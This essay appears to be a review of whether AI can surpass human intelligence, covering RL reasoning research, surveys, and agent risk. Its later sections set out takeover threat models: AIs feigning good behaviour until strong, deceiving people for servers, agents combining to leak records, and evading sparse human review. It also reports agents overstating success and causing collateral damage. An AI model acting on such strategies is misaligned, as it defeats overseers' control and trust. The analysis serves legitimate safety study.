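If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the two right ones. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same score, so the model can't learn from them. AlphaZero avoided this problem because it played against an opponent as strong as itself, so every game that wasn't a draw had a winner to learn from.

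In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up or did better with hundreds.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves one of them in 80% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 40%. But with 256 attempts, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only one.

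*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites further studies in which base models already backtracked and checked their work. These findings cast doubt on the popular account that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, developed self-verification and reflection on its own. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), for example, gives this account.

Other researchers replied that pass@k overstates the base models' ability. Answers in the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted only attempts in which both the reasoning and the answer were correct, the trained models kept an advantage even with many attempts. Researchers at Nvidia found in 2025 that much longer training on more varied problems let a small model solve some tasks that its base model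 never solved. The largest gains were on tasks where the base model had been weakest.

The order of the problems may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model most needs to learn from problems just beyond its reach, but it has no successful attempts at them to copy. The paper argues that some outside structure has to help first. Similarly, a teacher may start a pupil who can't do long division on easier sums.

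*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, from October 2026, tests several explanations of what RL adds by intervening in a base model as it works on hard competition problems. Its subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", summarises the result. This falls between the two sides' positions, although the experiment covers only one trained model and its base.

The dispute is partly about what counts as having an ability. A model that chooses words at random could in theory write any proof. If a proof has 100 crucial steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in 10^30 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. In practice, nobody could have obtained the proof from the base model, even if training only made an existing answer more likely.

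Whether the trained models can exceed people matters more for the near-optimality hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results that go beyond known human solutions, including faster matrix multiplication methods from 2025 and a 2026 proof about the equations of fluid flow. If these results hold, human text does not set a firm ceiling in fields where researchers or computers can check the answers.

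Checks may become more important as developers run out of new human text. Genewein and colleagues report that models can get worse if they train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output. One reason is that rare ideas can disappear. If an idea appears in one document in 1,000 and a model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor, there is more than one chance in three that none of them contains the idea. AlphaZero could learn from its own games because its search improved on the network's suggested moves before the network trained on them. A language model needs a similar way to select or improve its output, which is much harder to provide for a political essay than for a proof.

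### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of the researchers behind DeepMind's report, proposes a deeper limit, which he calls the "abstraction barrier". He hypothesizes that a language model can recombine human concepts but cannot discover fundamentally new ones, because it receives concepts already formed. People formed concepts such as force from their experience of the physical world, then put them into words and equations.

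Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that includes only the science known before Newton. They think it is highly improbable that this model could work out general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but no person could have done it either. Between Newton's *Principia* (1687) and general relativity (1915), thousands of people invented new mathematics, built better instruments and found facts that Newton's theory could not explain, such as a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. A fairer test would give a model what Einstein had. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) quotes a version from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity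 by itself.

If the abstraction barrier is real, AI might exceed people only in speed and memory, though many systems working together might still achieve far more than any human group. The same could be true if human intelligence is near an optimum. But unlike an optimum, the barrier is something a system could get past, by learning from raw observations and testing its ideas in experiments. Genewein and colleagues note that this would slow the system down, since a chemical reaction takes as long for a machine as for a person.

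### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Researchers have begun to build the models that such a test requires. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to forget recent science does not work reliably, especially when the later knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old text.

Levine and colleagues trained a model called talkie on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They gave it a few short programs in Python, a language from 1991, and asked it to write new ones. Given 100 attempts at each problem, talkie solved some, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In its best-known success, they gave it a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

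That goes slightly beyond talkie's training text, since it suggests the model understood that decoding reverses encoding. Larger models of this kind did better, though progress was slow. But the test requires much less than inventing a new concept, because the examples already contained nearly everything needed for the answer.

These models are still too weak to show much about the abstraction barrier. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on difficult school science questions, most with four options. Their own model, trained on text up to 1913, got 27.9% right, barely better than guessing. Talkie got 35.6%, and a smaller modern model got 51.6%. Whatever the reason for the older models' low scores, a model that does this badly at school science could hardly be expected to discover relativity.

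Part of the weakness comes from the text. Scanning software often garbles old books, and Levine and colleagues found that models learn only 30% as efficiently from raw scanned text as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They also compared talkie with a model of the same design trained on modern web pages, and about half of the gap in test scores disappeared once they removed questions about things nobody knew in 1930.

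Later knowledge can also get into the training data by accident, through a modern introduction or a wrong date in a library catalogue. Talkie learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and that Germany was divided after the Second World War. A few leaks like these hardly affect a coding test, but one footnote about curved space could invalidate a test of whether a model can discover relativity.

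### Which explanation fits best

The experiments best support the view that imitation keeps AI close to the human level and automatic checks let it go further. In chess, models that imitated weak players stalled far below the best possible play, while AlphaZero, which learned from the results of its own games, did not. The idea that human intelligence is near an optimum doesn't explain either result.

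AI systems are weak in some abilities because parts of the system are missing. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning, although its training data had not changed.

It is less clear whether human data limits AI in fields without automatic checks. AI is more persuasive than elite debaters, although no program can check an argument as it checks a proof. But when AI was held to human length and speed, it only tied with them. This could mean that people are near the optimum, that the model learned from people how to argue, or that its training included too little feedback about which arguments work.

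Forecasting may be a way to tell these possibilities apart. Developers could take a model trained only on data from before 1931, have it predict the events of 1931, give it the outcomes, and continue year by year to the present. In a few weeks, it could get more feedback than a human forecaster gets in a lifetime. Developers could then compare its predictions of future events with those of the best human forecasters. If the model did no better, lack of feedback would be a much less likely explanation. That wouldn't establish that human intelligence is near an optimum, because the events might be too unpredictable for anyone to forecast better.

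## What surveys and forecasters expect

Most surveys of AI researchers ask when AI will match people, so the answers don't show how far they expect it to go afterwards. One researcher might expect AI to reach the human level in 2030 and stay there, while another might expect it to get there in 2100 and then go far beyond. A few research groups have also asked what will happen after AI reaches the human level.

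### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It asks them to imagine that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) exists, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then estimate how likely machines are to be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point, and within thirty years. No other large survey has measured opinion on the near-optimality hypothesis more directly.

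*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the median answers from the first three surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Vastly better within 2 years | Vastly better within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 10% | 60% |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) counted machines as vastly better than humans if they were either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so its median of 60% doesn't show that most researchers reject the hypothesis. A machine that reasoned no better than a good lawyer but cost a thousandth as much would qualify, so someone who agreed entirely with Chollet could answer 90%. To ask about the quality of thought alone, AI Impacts would have to rule out cost and speed, for example by asking whether the best human experts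 could still match the machine if they had years to think.

Low answers are just as hard to interpret. Respondents who gave 20% may have thought that people are near an optimum, that thirty years is too short, or that some professions will always need a human body.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the expected date of HLMI became 12 years earlier, but the median chances of vastly better machines stayed at 10% and 60%. Recent progress apparently persuaded researchers that AI would match people sooner, but did not change their views on how far it would go afterwards. The medians may also have stayed the same partly because people tend to answer in round numbers.

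AI Impacts also asked about faster technological progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 gave a 20% chance of an explosive improvement in technology within two years of HLMI. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a median of 80% for within thirty years. Respondents thus considered rapid progress more likely than vastly better machines. This makes sense if they expected much of the progress to come from large numbers of fast machines, which the hypothesis allows.

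Respondents also judged an argument for an intelligence explosion. It holds that once AI systems do nearly all research, they will speed up research on AI itself, and within five years technology could be advancing more than ten times as fast. In 2016 about half of the respondents thought this argument unlikely to be broadly correct, and about three in ten thought it likely. By 2022 the median answer was "about even chance". Agreeing with the argument would not count against near-optimality, because the argument is about the pace of technology, not the quality of thought.

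### Who answers, and what wording does to the answers

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving had moved earlier again, to 2042. Over eight years, the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 18.

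Only 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited to the fourth survey replied, compared with 15% in 2023 and 21% in 2016. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may be less likely to open such a survey. Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate how robust the method is. Her team found in 2023 that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. That is reassuring about characteristics the team could look up, such as where people work, but the team couldn't check whether people who didn't reply held different opinions.

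The AI Impacts survey may also be biased in the other direction. Leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list, so the survey probably under-represents their staff, who may expect more of AI than academics do.

Wording is a bigger problem. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task and, separately, when they will be able to do every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Yet in the fourth survey researchers put the second date at 2098, 56 years after the first. In 2023 the gap was 69 years. Perhaps people picture small, separate pieces of work when they read "task" and a surgeon or a judge when they read "occupation".

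The dates also depend on the analysis. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The figures for vastly better machines don't have this problem, because they are medians of the answers. But if changing "task" to "occupation" in a question can move a forecast by half a century, the rise from 50% to 60% means very little.

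### Surveys that mention superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey they carried out in 2012 and 2013. They asked how soon after human-level AI there would be machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty.

The sample leaned towards people who already took the idea seriously. Of the 170 who replied, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited AI researchers. Those 29 gave medians of 5% and 50%. The 50% figure, for thirty years, matches the 2016 AI Impacts median, although Müller and Bostrom asked about "most" professions rather than all.

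Neither group of researchers gave people a way to say that superintelligence would never come. Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, did so in 2016, when he surveyed Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an honour for senior researchers. He used Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) gives the results:

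- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

A quarter of these senior researchers thought AI would never far exceed people in nearly every field. This is the best evidence that a sizeable minority of experts agreed with something like the hypothesis, but Etzioni didn't ask for their reasons, and some may have thought AI would never even match people. The survey is also ten years old, and the researchers had seen far less from AI when they answered it.

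The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% of them thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives 69.6% for superintelligence. The researchers apparently consider the step from AGI to superintelligence harder. Still, researchers can hope to make such a breakthrough, whereas no breakthrough could take AI past a real optimum.

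In the same survey, 5.9% said that superintelligence already exists. Cybernews had defined it as AI that considerably exceeds the best experts in a wide range of fields. A system with very uneven abilities could meet that definition if the range left out the fields where it is weak, so people who agree about what present systems can do may still disagree about whether to call them superintelligent.

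### Why sceptics and worriers disagree

Surveys seldom record the reasons for people's answers. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI and closely examined why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them.

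Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptical about the risk, and the other eleven were experts concerned about it. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The two groups' forecasts hardly moved. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and several of its members attributed the change to outside events, such as policymakers paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

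Belief in the near-optimality hypothesis does not seem to explain why the sceptics worried less about AI, because they too expected it to surpass the human level. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%.

Rosenberg and colleagues did find a disagreement about how long AI would take to get far beyond people in all relevant domains, and they list it among four main causes of the gap. The other three were disagreements about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

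They don't say how much of the gap each cause explains, but simple arithmetic suggests that timing can't explain most of it. The concerned group's final estimate was about 167 times the sceptics'. Suppose that only AI far beyond people could cause such a catastrophe, and that the sceptics gave a 10% chance of such AI by 2100 while the concerned group gave 90%. That difference would account for a factor of 9, so the sceptics would still have to think such an AI about 18 times less likely to cause a catastrophe than the concerned group did.

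The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of a wider set of harms within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. Both groups also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines what happens. The median was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. One sceptic wrote that AIs "could (and likely will) eventually have massive power". People who expect this are not relying on a permanent limit to AI's intelligence near the human level, although an AI could also gain power through speed and numbers.

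Some sceptics expected a "long tail" of tasks that would still require humans, or thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. They were predicting that AI's abilities would stay uneven, not that human intelligence is near an optimum. The project had 22 participants, whom the organisers chose for their disagreement about risk, so it can show that informed people rejected the danger for other reasons, but not how common those reasons are.

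### From AGI to superintelligence in 33 months

casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked forecasters on Metaculus how long after the first "weak" AGI the first superintelligent AI would appear. The median answer was 42 months in November 2024, 30 in July 2025 and 32.6 in October 2025, when 332 people had made a forecast.

Forecasts vary widely around the median. In Metaculus's July 2025 figures, the middle half of the forecast ran from 8 months to 10 years, with a 12% chance that superintelligence would take more than 50 years. The forecast time to a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions, was a little shorter, at 22.4 months in October 2025.

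These forecasts could be right even if the hypothesis is true, again because of how they define their terms. A system counts as a weak AGI if it passes a few tests, including school mathematics and an old video game. To count as superintelligent in casens's question, it must be able to do anything that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best people in each field. Neither definition requires a system to think better than the best humans already do. An AI that met the superintelligence standard and then stopped improving would fit the hypothesis.

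The forecasters also have little to gain from accuracy on this question, because it stays open until 2150 and the period they are forecasting doesn't begin until there is a weak AGI. On most Metaculus questions, they find out within months how well they did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has mostly considered how soon AI will reach high human levels. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's survey from April and May of that year. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. The panel has also compared slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The rapid scenario also describes speed, with AI doing years of research in days or weeks.

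The scenario question's wording also led to a misreading. Panel members estimated what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as the closest match, with no option for "none of these". The experts' average for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. A panel member could be nearly certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

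### How good experts have been so far

Experts have often underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and AI experts at 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Those forecasters took part in the tournament that led to the adversarial collaboration.

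The errors don't all go in the same direction. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected the first weakly general AI in September 2027. By July 2026 they had pushed the date back by eleven months.

Past underestimates of the speed of progress are a reason to expect AI to match people sooner than the surveys suggest. They are a weaker reason to dismiss a limit, because forecasters can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about where it stops. AI researchers know a lot about training models, but few of them study how close human reasoning comes to the best possible, so their views on that question deserve less weight than their views on next year's models.

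Many researchers also worry about harms that AI could cause without being much smarter than people. Portfolio reports that in AI Impacts' fourth survey, 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

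## What an uneven profile would mean for the risk from AI agents

People who write about AI risk draw three different conclusions from the possibility that AI agents will stay uneven, far better than people at some things and worse at others.

- The risk is lower, because an agent with serious weaknesses can't carry out a long plan without human help.
- The risk is still high, because agents no cleverer than people could prevail through speed and numbers.
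- The risk is of a different kind, because strong skills combined with poor judgement cause accidents, and one dangerous skill may be enough to do serious harm.

The case for lower risk depends on valleys, which a limit near the human level would not create.

### The weakest step

Morris and colleagues think a very uneven agent is arguably less likely to escape human control than one with even abilities. It may be a specialist that lacks the breadth to carry out a plan across several fields, so it would still need people to fill the gaps. They call for research to find out whether the risk is in fact lower.

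The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists abilities that could together let an AI undermine human control. They include hiding its behaviour from overseers, planning and acting by itself in complex environments, and evading attempts to regain control. An agent with only some of these abilities should be easier to stop.

A simple model shows how much one weakness can matter. Suppose a plan has ten steps and fails if any of them fails. The agent gets nine of the steps right 99% of the time and the tenth only 5% of the time. Its chance of completing the plan is

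0.99⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 4.6%.

The agent's average success rate per step is 89.6%. An agent with that rate at every step would complete the plan 33% of the time, about seven times as often as the uneven agent. Making the nine strong steps perfect would raise the uneven agent's chance of completing the plan only to 5%, but raising its success rate on the weak step to 50% would raise that chance to 46%. The lowest success rate therefore matters more than the average for plans like this one, because the chance of completing the plan can't exceed the chance of completing its weakest step.

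A weak ability limits an agent only in plans that require that ability. An agent that can't organise a child's summer camps may still be able to break into a bank's computers.

Current agents fail in roughly this way. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents' failures, finds that agents often get most individual actions right but still fail the task. This may be because they seldom notice and undo early mistakes.

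### Fifty attempts

A cheap agent can try many times. If each attempt has a 4.6% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.046)⁵⁰ ≈ 90%.

The weak step then offers little protection. But *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that this formula gives an upper limit, and the true chance is lower if the attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

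In the extreme case, the weak step always works against one target in twenty and never works against the others. A single attempt on a random target still succeeds 4.6% of the time, but the chance that at least one of fifty attempts on the same target succeeds is only 5%, because retrying doesn't remove the cause of the failure.

Detection also reduces the chance of success. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and q the chance that a failed attempt alerts someone who puts a stop to the rest. With many attempts available, the chance of eventual success is about

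s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)).

| Conditions | Chance of success within 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, no detection | 90% |
| Results of any two attempts have a correlation of 0.1 | 55% |
| Weak step works against 1 target in 20, and there it always works | 5% |
| Independent, but each failure has a 10% chance of ending the attempts | 32% |
| Independent, but each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attempts | 9% |

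The 55% comes from a formula by Bay and Yearick that assumes a particular pattern of easy and hard cases. Even a correlation of 0.1 means that after one attempt has succeeded, another has a 14% chance of succeeding instead of 4.6%.

Real attempts seem to share causes of failure. METR, a research group that measures the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete half the time, has run the same agent repeatedly on the same task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all the runs had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have agreed about 60% of the time.

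The relation between length and failure is harder to interpret. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. An agent that finishes half of all two-hour tasks would then finish a quarter of four-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 39 minutes. The task length for 80% success would therefore be about a third of the length for 50% success, but Mineault and colleagues found that it was about a fifth. Ord concluded in 2026 that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

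Zhao shows that METR's curve doesn't establish this. The same curve could appear if some tasks were riskier than others, whether the risk within each task stayed constant or even rose. We would expect such differences between tasks if some of them include a step that requires an ability in which the agent is weak and others don't.

Repeated attempts also help less when the agent can't tell which one worked. Bay and Yearick point out that a model may produce a right answer but fail to pick it out, unless something like a test suite or a proof checker can identify it. An agent writing an attack program can test fifty versions in private and use the best, but it can't test lies that way on the guard it has to deceive. The steps that are easiest to retry in private are therefore often those a computer can check, and developers can already train agents intensively on those.

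### Strategy in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman (2022) make another argument for lower risk in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI will far surpass people in many fields, including hacking, and doubt only that it will gain a large advantage in long-range strategy.

They distinguish work that people can evaluate once it is done, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from strategies whose value becomes clear only years later. Because the world is partly chaotic, greater intelligence helps less with predictions further into the future. They therefore expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

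Barak and Edelman compare two imagined companies, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and one run and staffed entirely by AI. If the AI executive has little advantage over the human one, the first company can compete. Similarly, people helped by AI systems with short-term goals could hold their own against a hostile AI with long-term goals. To win, the hostile AI would have to be stronger than people with that help, not just stronger than people are today.

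Barak and Edelman's evidence includes test scores that Swedish men received when they entered the army. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, lawyers and judges 0.9, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and members of parliament 0.7. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

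This is weak evidence about machines. In the same data, heads of companies with fewer than 25 employees scored only 0.4 above average, so scores rose with company size. Voters and company boards also choose leaders for many reasons besides their ability to plan. Nobody in the data was far outside the human range, so the scores can't show how much a much greater advantage would help.

Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term strategy is hard to train. Suppose an agent gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. It will reach the reward in 12% of 20-step tasks but only 0.5% of 50-step tasks, so it has few successes to learn from. Developers have made progress since 2022. Task length grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Mythos, but those tasks are still much shorter than the years-long plans Barak and Edelman had in mind.

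One reader of their essay replied that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works. Another objected that scientists and engineers pursue long-term goals too. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before it was clear the approach would succeed, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof.

A more important weakness is that harm may not require a long-range strategy. An agent could break into a computer system in hours, and during a longer plan it could respond to events it had not predicted. Barak and Edelman accept that short-term systems bring their own risks, but they hope people will use the same systems for defence, for example to write provably secure software.

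That defence may not be ready in time. Toner warns that if progress is uneven, AI might be slow to improve at the work people are counting on it to do, such as defending against cyberattacks and biological weapons or making other AI systems safer. She therefore recommends developing these uses now instead of waiting for AI to improve generally.

### Numbers instead of depth

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) argues that AI systems would not need to think better than people to defeat them. He assumes for the sake of argument that the systems want to do this and cooperate with one another, then asks whether they could succeed.

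His estimate starts from the cost of creating a human-level system compared with the cost of running it. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power that went into training could then run the system for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 317 million years. A developer could use it to run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age.

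These figures are rough assumptions about a system that might exist around 2036. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, there would be about three million, roughly the number of people in the United States armed forces and reserves. But the copies could earn money and rent more machines.

Karnofsky thinks people might not switch the machines off in time, because the systems would mostly behave well until they were strong enough to win. Rebels often do the same, avoiding isolated attacks that are bound to fail. In the meantime, the systems might pay people to rent servers for them, or deceive people into doing so. He expects some warning signs, but doubts that scattered incidents would make the world stop using AI.

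Karnofsky gives a good reason not to feel safe just because human intelligence is near an optimum. His answer to the argument from valleys is much weaker, because he assumes that each copy can do any intellectual work that a person can do remotely. Copies of an uneven system have the same valleys as the original, so if the original can never do some essential step, 300 million copies can't either. If it can do the step occasionally, extra copies help only to the extent that their attempts are independent, and a very large number of attempts is hard to hide.

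Others defend a more modest version of his position. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that limited systems can be hard to control if people use enough of them or connect them to important decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, but that losing control at one level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a more important one. For example, a company that loses control of its ordering system might still be able to shut it down.

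### Overseeing a crowd

*How Smart Are Humans?*, an online post, argues that supervising AI systems or confining them to a closed environment is more realistic if their main advantages are that people can copy them and run them faster. The post suggests that humans may owe most of their lead over other animals to language. Such an advantage might not be repeatable, so AI development might produce "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". The post still predicts that unchecked AI systems will end up with most of the power on Earth because of their numbers and speed.

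A commenter replied that the two situations are "strategically isomorphic", meaning they pose the same problem. On this view, a group of AI systems that is collectively far smarter than any group of people is as hard to oversee as one brilliant system.

The author agreed about a large group that interacts freely for a long time, but pointed out that people have more options with a group. They can keep the copies apart and still get useful work from them. They can also make each copy safe before it interacts with the others, and set rules for their interactions. If extra ability comes from extra memory and processors, people can limit the supply of that hardware too.

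The source of AI agents' advantage affects how well people can oversee them. Suppose a thousand agents write 100,000 pages of plans and records a day, and people can read a random 2% of them. If a harmful scheme takes up 50 of those pages, there is a 64% chance that somebody will read at least one. Doubling the number of readers raises this to 87%. But hiring more readers won't help if the agents' reasoning is too deep for any person to follow, because the readers won't recognise what is wrong.

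If the near-optimality hypothesis is true, able people could follow an agent's reasoning given enough time, which would be reassuring. But they might not have enough time, and developers may not want to keep agents apart, because agents are more useful when they work together.

Checking each agent separately is not enough either. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it alone. Suppose one agent can read customers' medical records but can't send messages outside the company, while another can send those messages but can't read the records. Each agent passes a test for leaking records, but they can leak the records together if the first can share them with the second.

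### Skill without judgement

An AI agent's weaknesses can also cause harm. Morris and colleagues describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman skill in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to use it safely. The golem of Jewish legend is a clay figure that follows orders too literally. An AI agent might similarly pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) provides evidence of this problem. It compares 16 models on tasks in a clean setting and in settings with hazards, such as faults or instructions planted to mislead the agent. When several hazards occurred together, the share of runs in which an agent caused collateral damage rose from 1.5% to 20.0%, and the share in which it overstated its success rose from 27.4% to 61.4%.

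The agents gave up in no more than 0.5% of runs, even when several hazards occurred together. They usually carried on where a person who lacked a skill might stop and ask for help. The six models that made the fewest false claims of success in tests without hazards had the largest increases in false claims when hazards were present, so the tests without hazards would have been a poor guide to which models people could trust.

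In the weakest-step model, a failed step only ends the plan, which is too optimistic if the failure itself does damage. Suppose an agent manages a company's files and correctly identifies which ones are out of date 95% of the time. Its mistakes waste some time if it stops whenever it is unsure, but the company may lose its records if the agent deletes files without checking. Greater speed makes this worse, because the agent can delete thousands of files before anyone notices.

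An uneven profile also makes it hard for people to know when to trust an agent. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see an AI do something brilliant may overestimate how well it does the things it is worst at, and rely on it too much. A person who can write a complex program can usually tell whether the program solved the problem, so people may expect the same of an agent.

This kind of overreliance can lead to what researchers call passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. This can happen without any plan by the AI and may happen gradually, so the weakest-step model does not apply. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites researchers who argue more generally that models based on component failure don't suit complex systems that include AI.

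### One dangerous ability

A harmful act may need only a few abilities. Suppose an agent is strong in seven abilities and weak in three others. A plan that requires two of the ten, chosen at random, has a 47% chance of requiring only strong ones. For a plan that requires five, the chance is only 8%. Unevenness therefore protects people much better against plans that need many abilities than against plans that need few.

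Morris and colleagues say that a sudden spike in AI's ability to find weaknesses in software could endanger power grids or banks before their defences caught up. But they think large catastrophes rarely depend on one narrow skill. Planning a biological attack takes both reasoning and specialised knowledge, so a rising and more even floor across a model's abilities may be a warning sign that it is becoming able to carry out such plans.

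They also doubt that one exceptional ability matters much when a system's weakest abilities are very poor. A system with brilliant mathematical reasoning may have little effect on the world if it has almost no memory and can't plan. The weakest abilities may therefore have to reach some minimum level before the strongest ones become dangerous, but nobody knows what that level is.

The safety policies of leading AI companies focus on dangerous abilities such as helping to make weapons or attack computers. But a separate limit on each ability can miss the risk from abilities that reinforce one another. Two models could both stay below every limit, yet one might be far more dangerous because of how its abilities combine.

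Early measurements suggest that combinations of traits matter. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores models on harmful motives, the ability to do harm, and the ability to avoid monitoring. The overall scores were low, from 0.06 to 0.17, and among the most capable models they did not simply rise with general ability. Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5 had similar totals for very different reasons, so a safeguard that worked well for one might do little for the other. The models tested include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have surpassed, so the low scores are weak evidence about the newest agents.

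Uneven progress is also harder to predict. If all abilities improved together, one trend would be enough to forecast them. Morris and colleagues warn that people who track only AI's weakest abilities could miss a sudden jump in another. Toner argues that the range of possible futures is also much wider because abilities can arrive in different orders. Ten abilities can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders. For example, AI could learn to repair software before or after it learns to attack it.

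### Filling the valleys

An agent doesn't need every ability itself if it can get help. In the ten-step example, a helper who succeeds at the weak step 99% of the time raises the chance of completing the plan from 4.6% to 90%. Fifty independent attempts would raise the chance as much, but they would be much more conspicuous.

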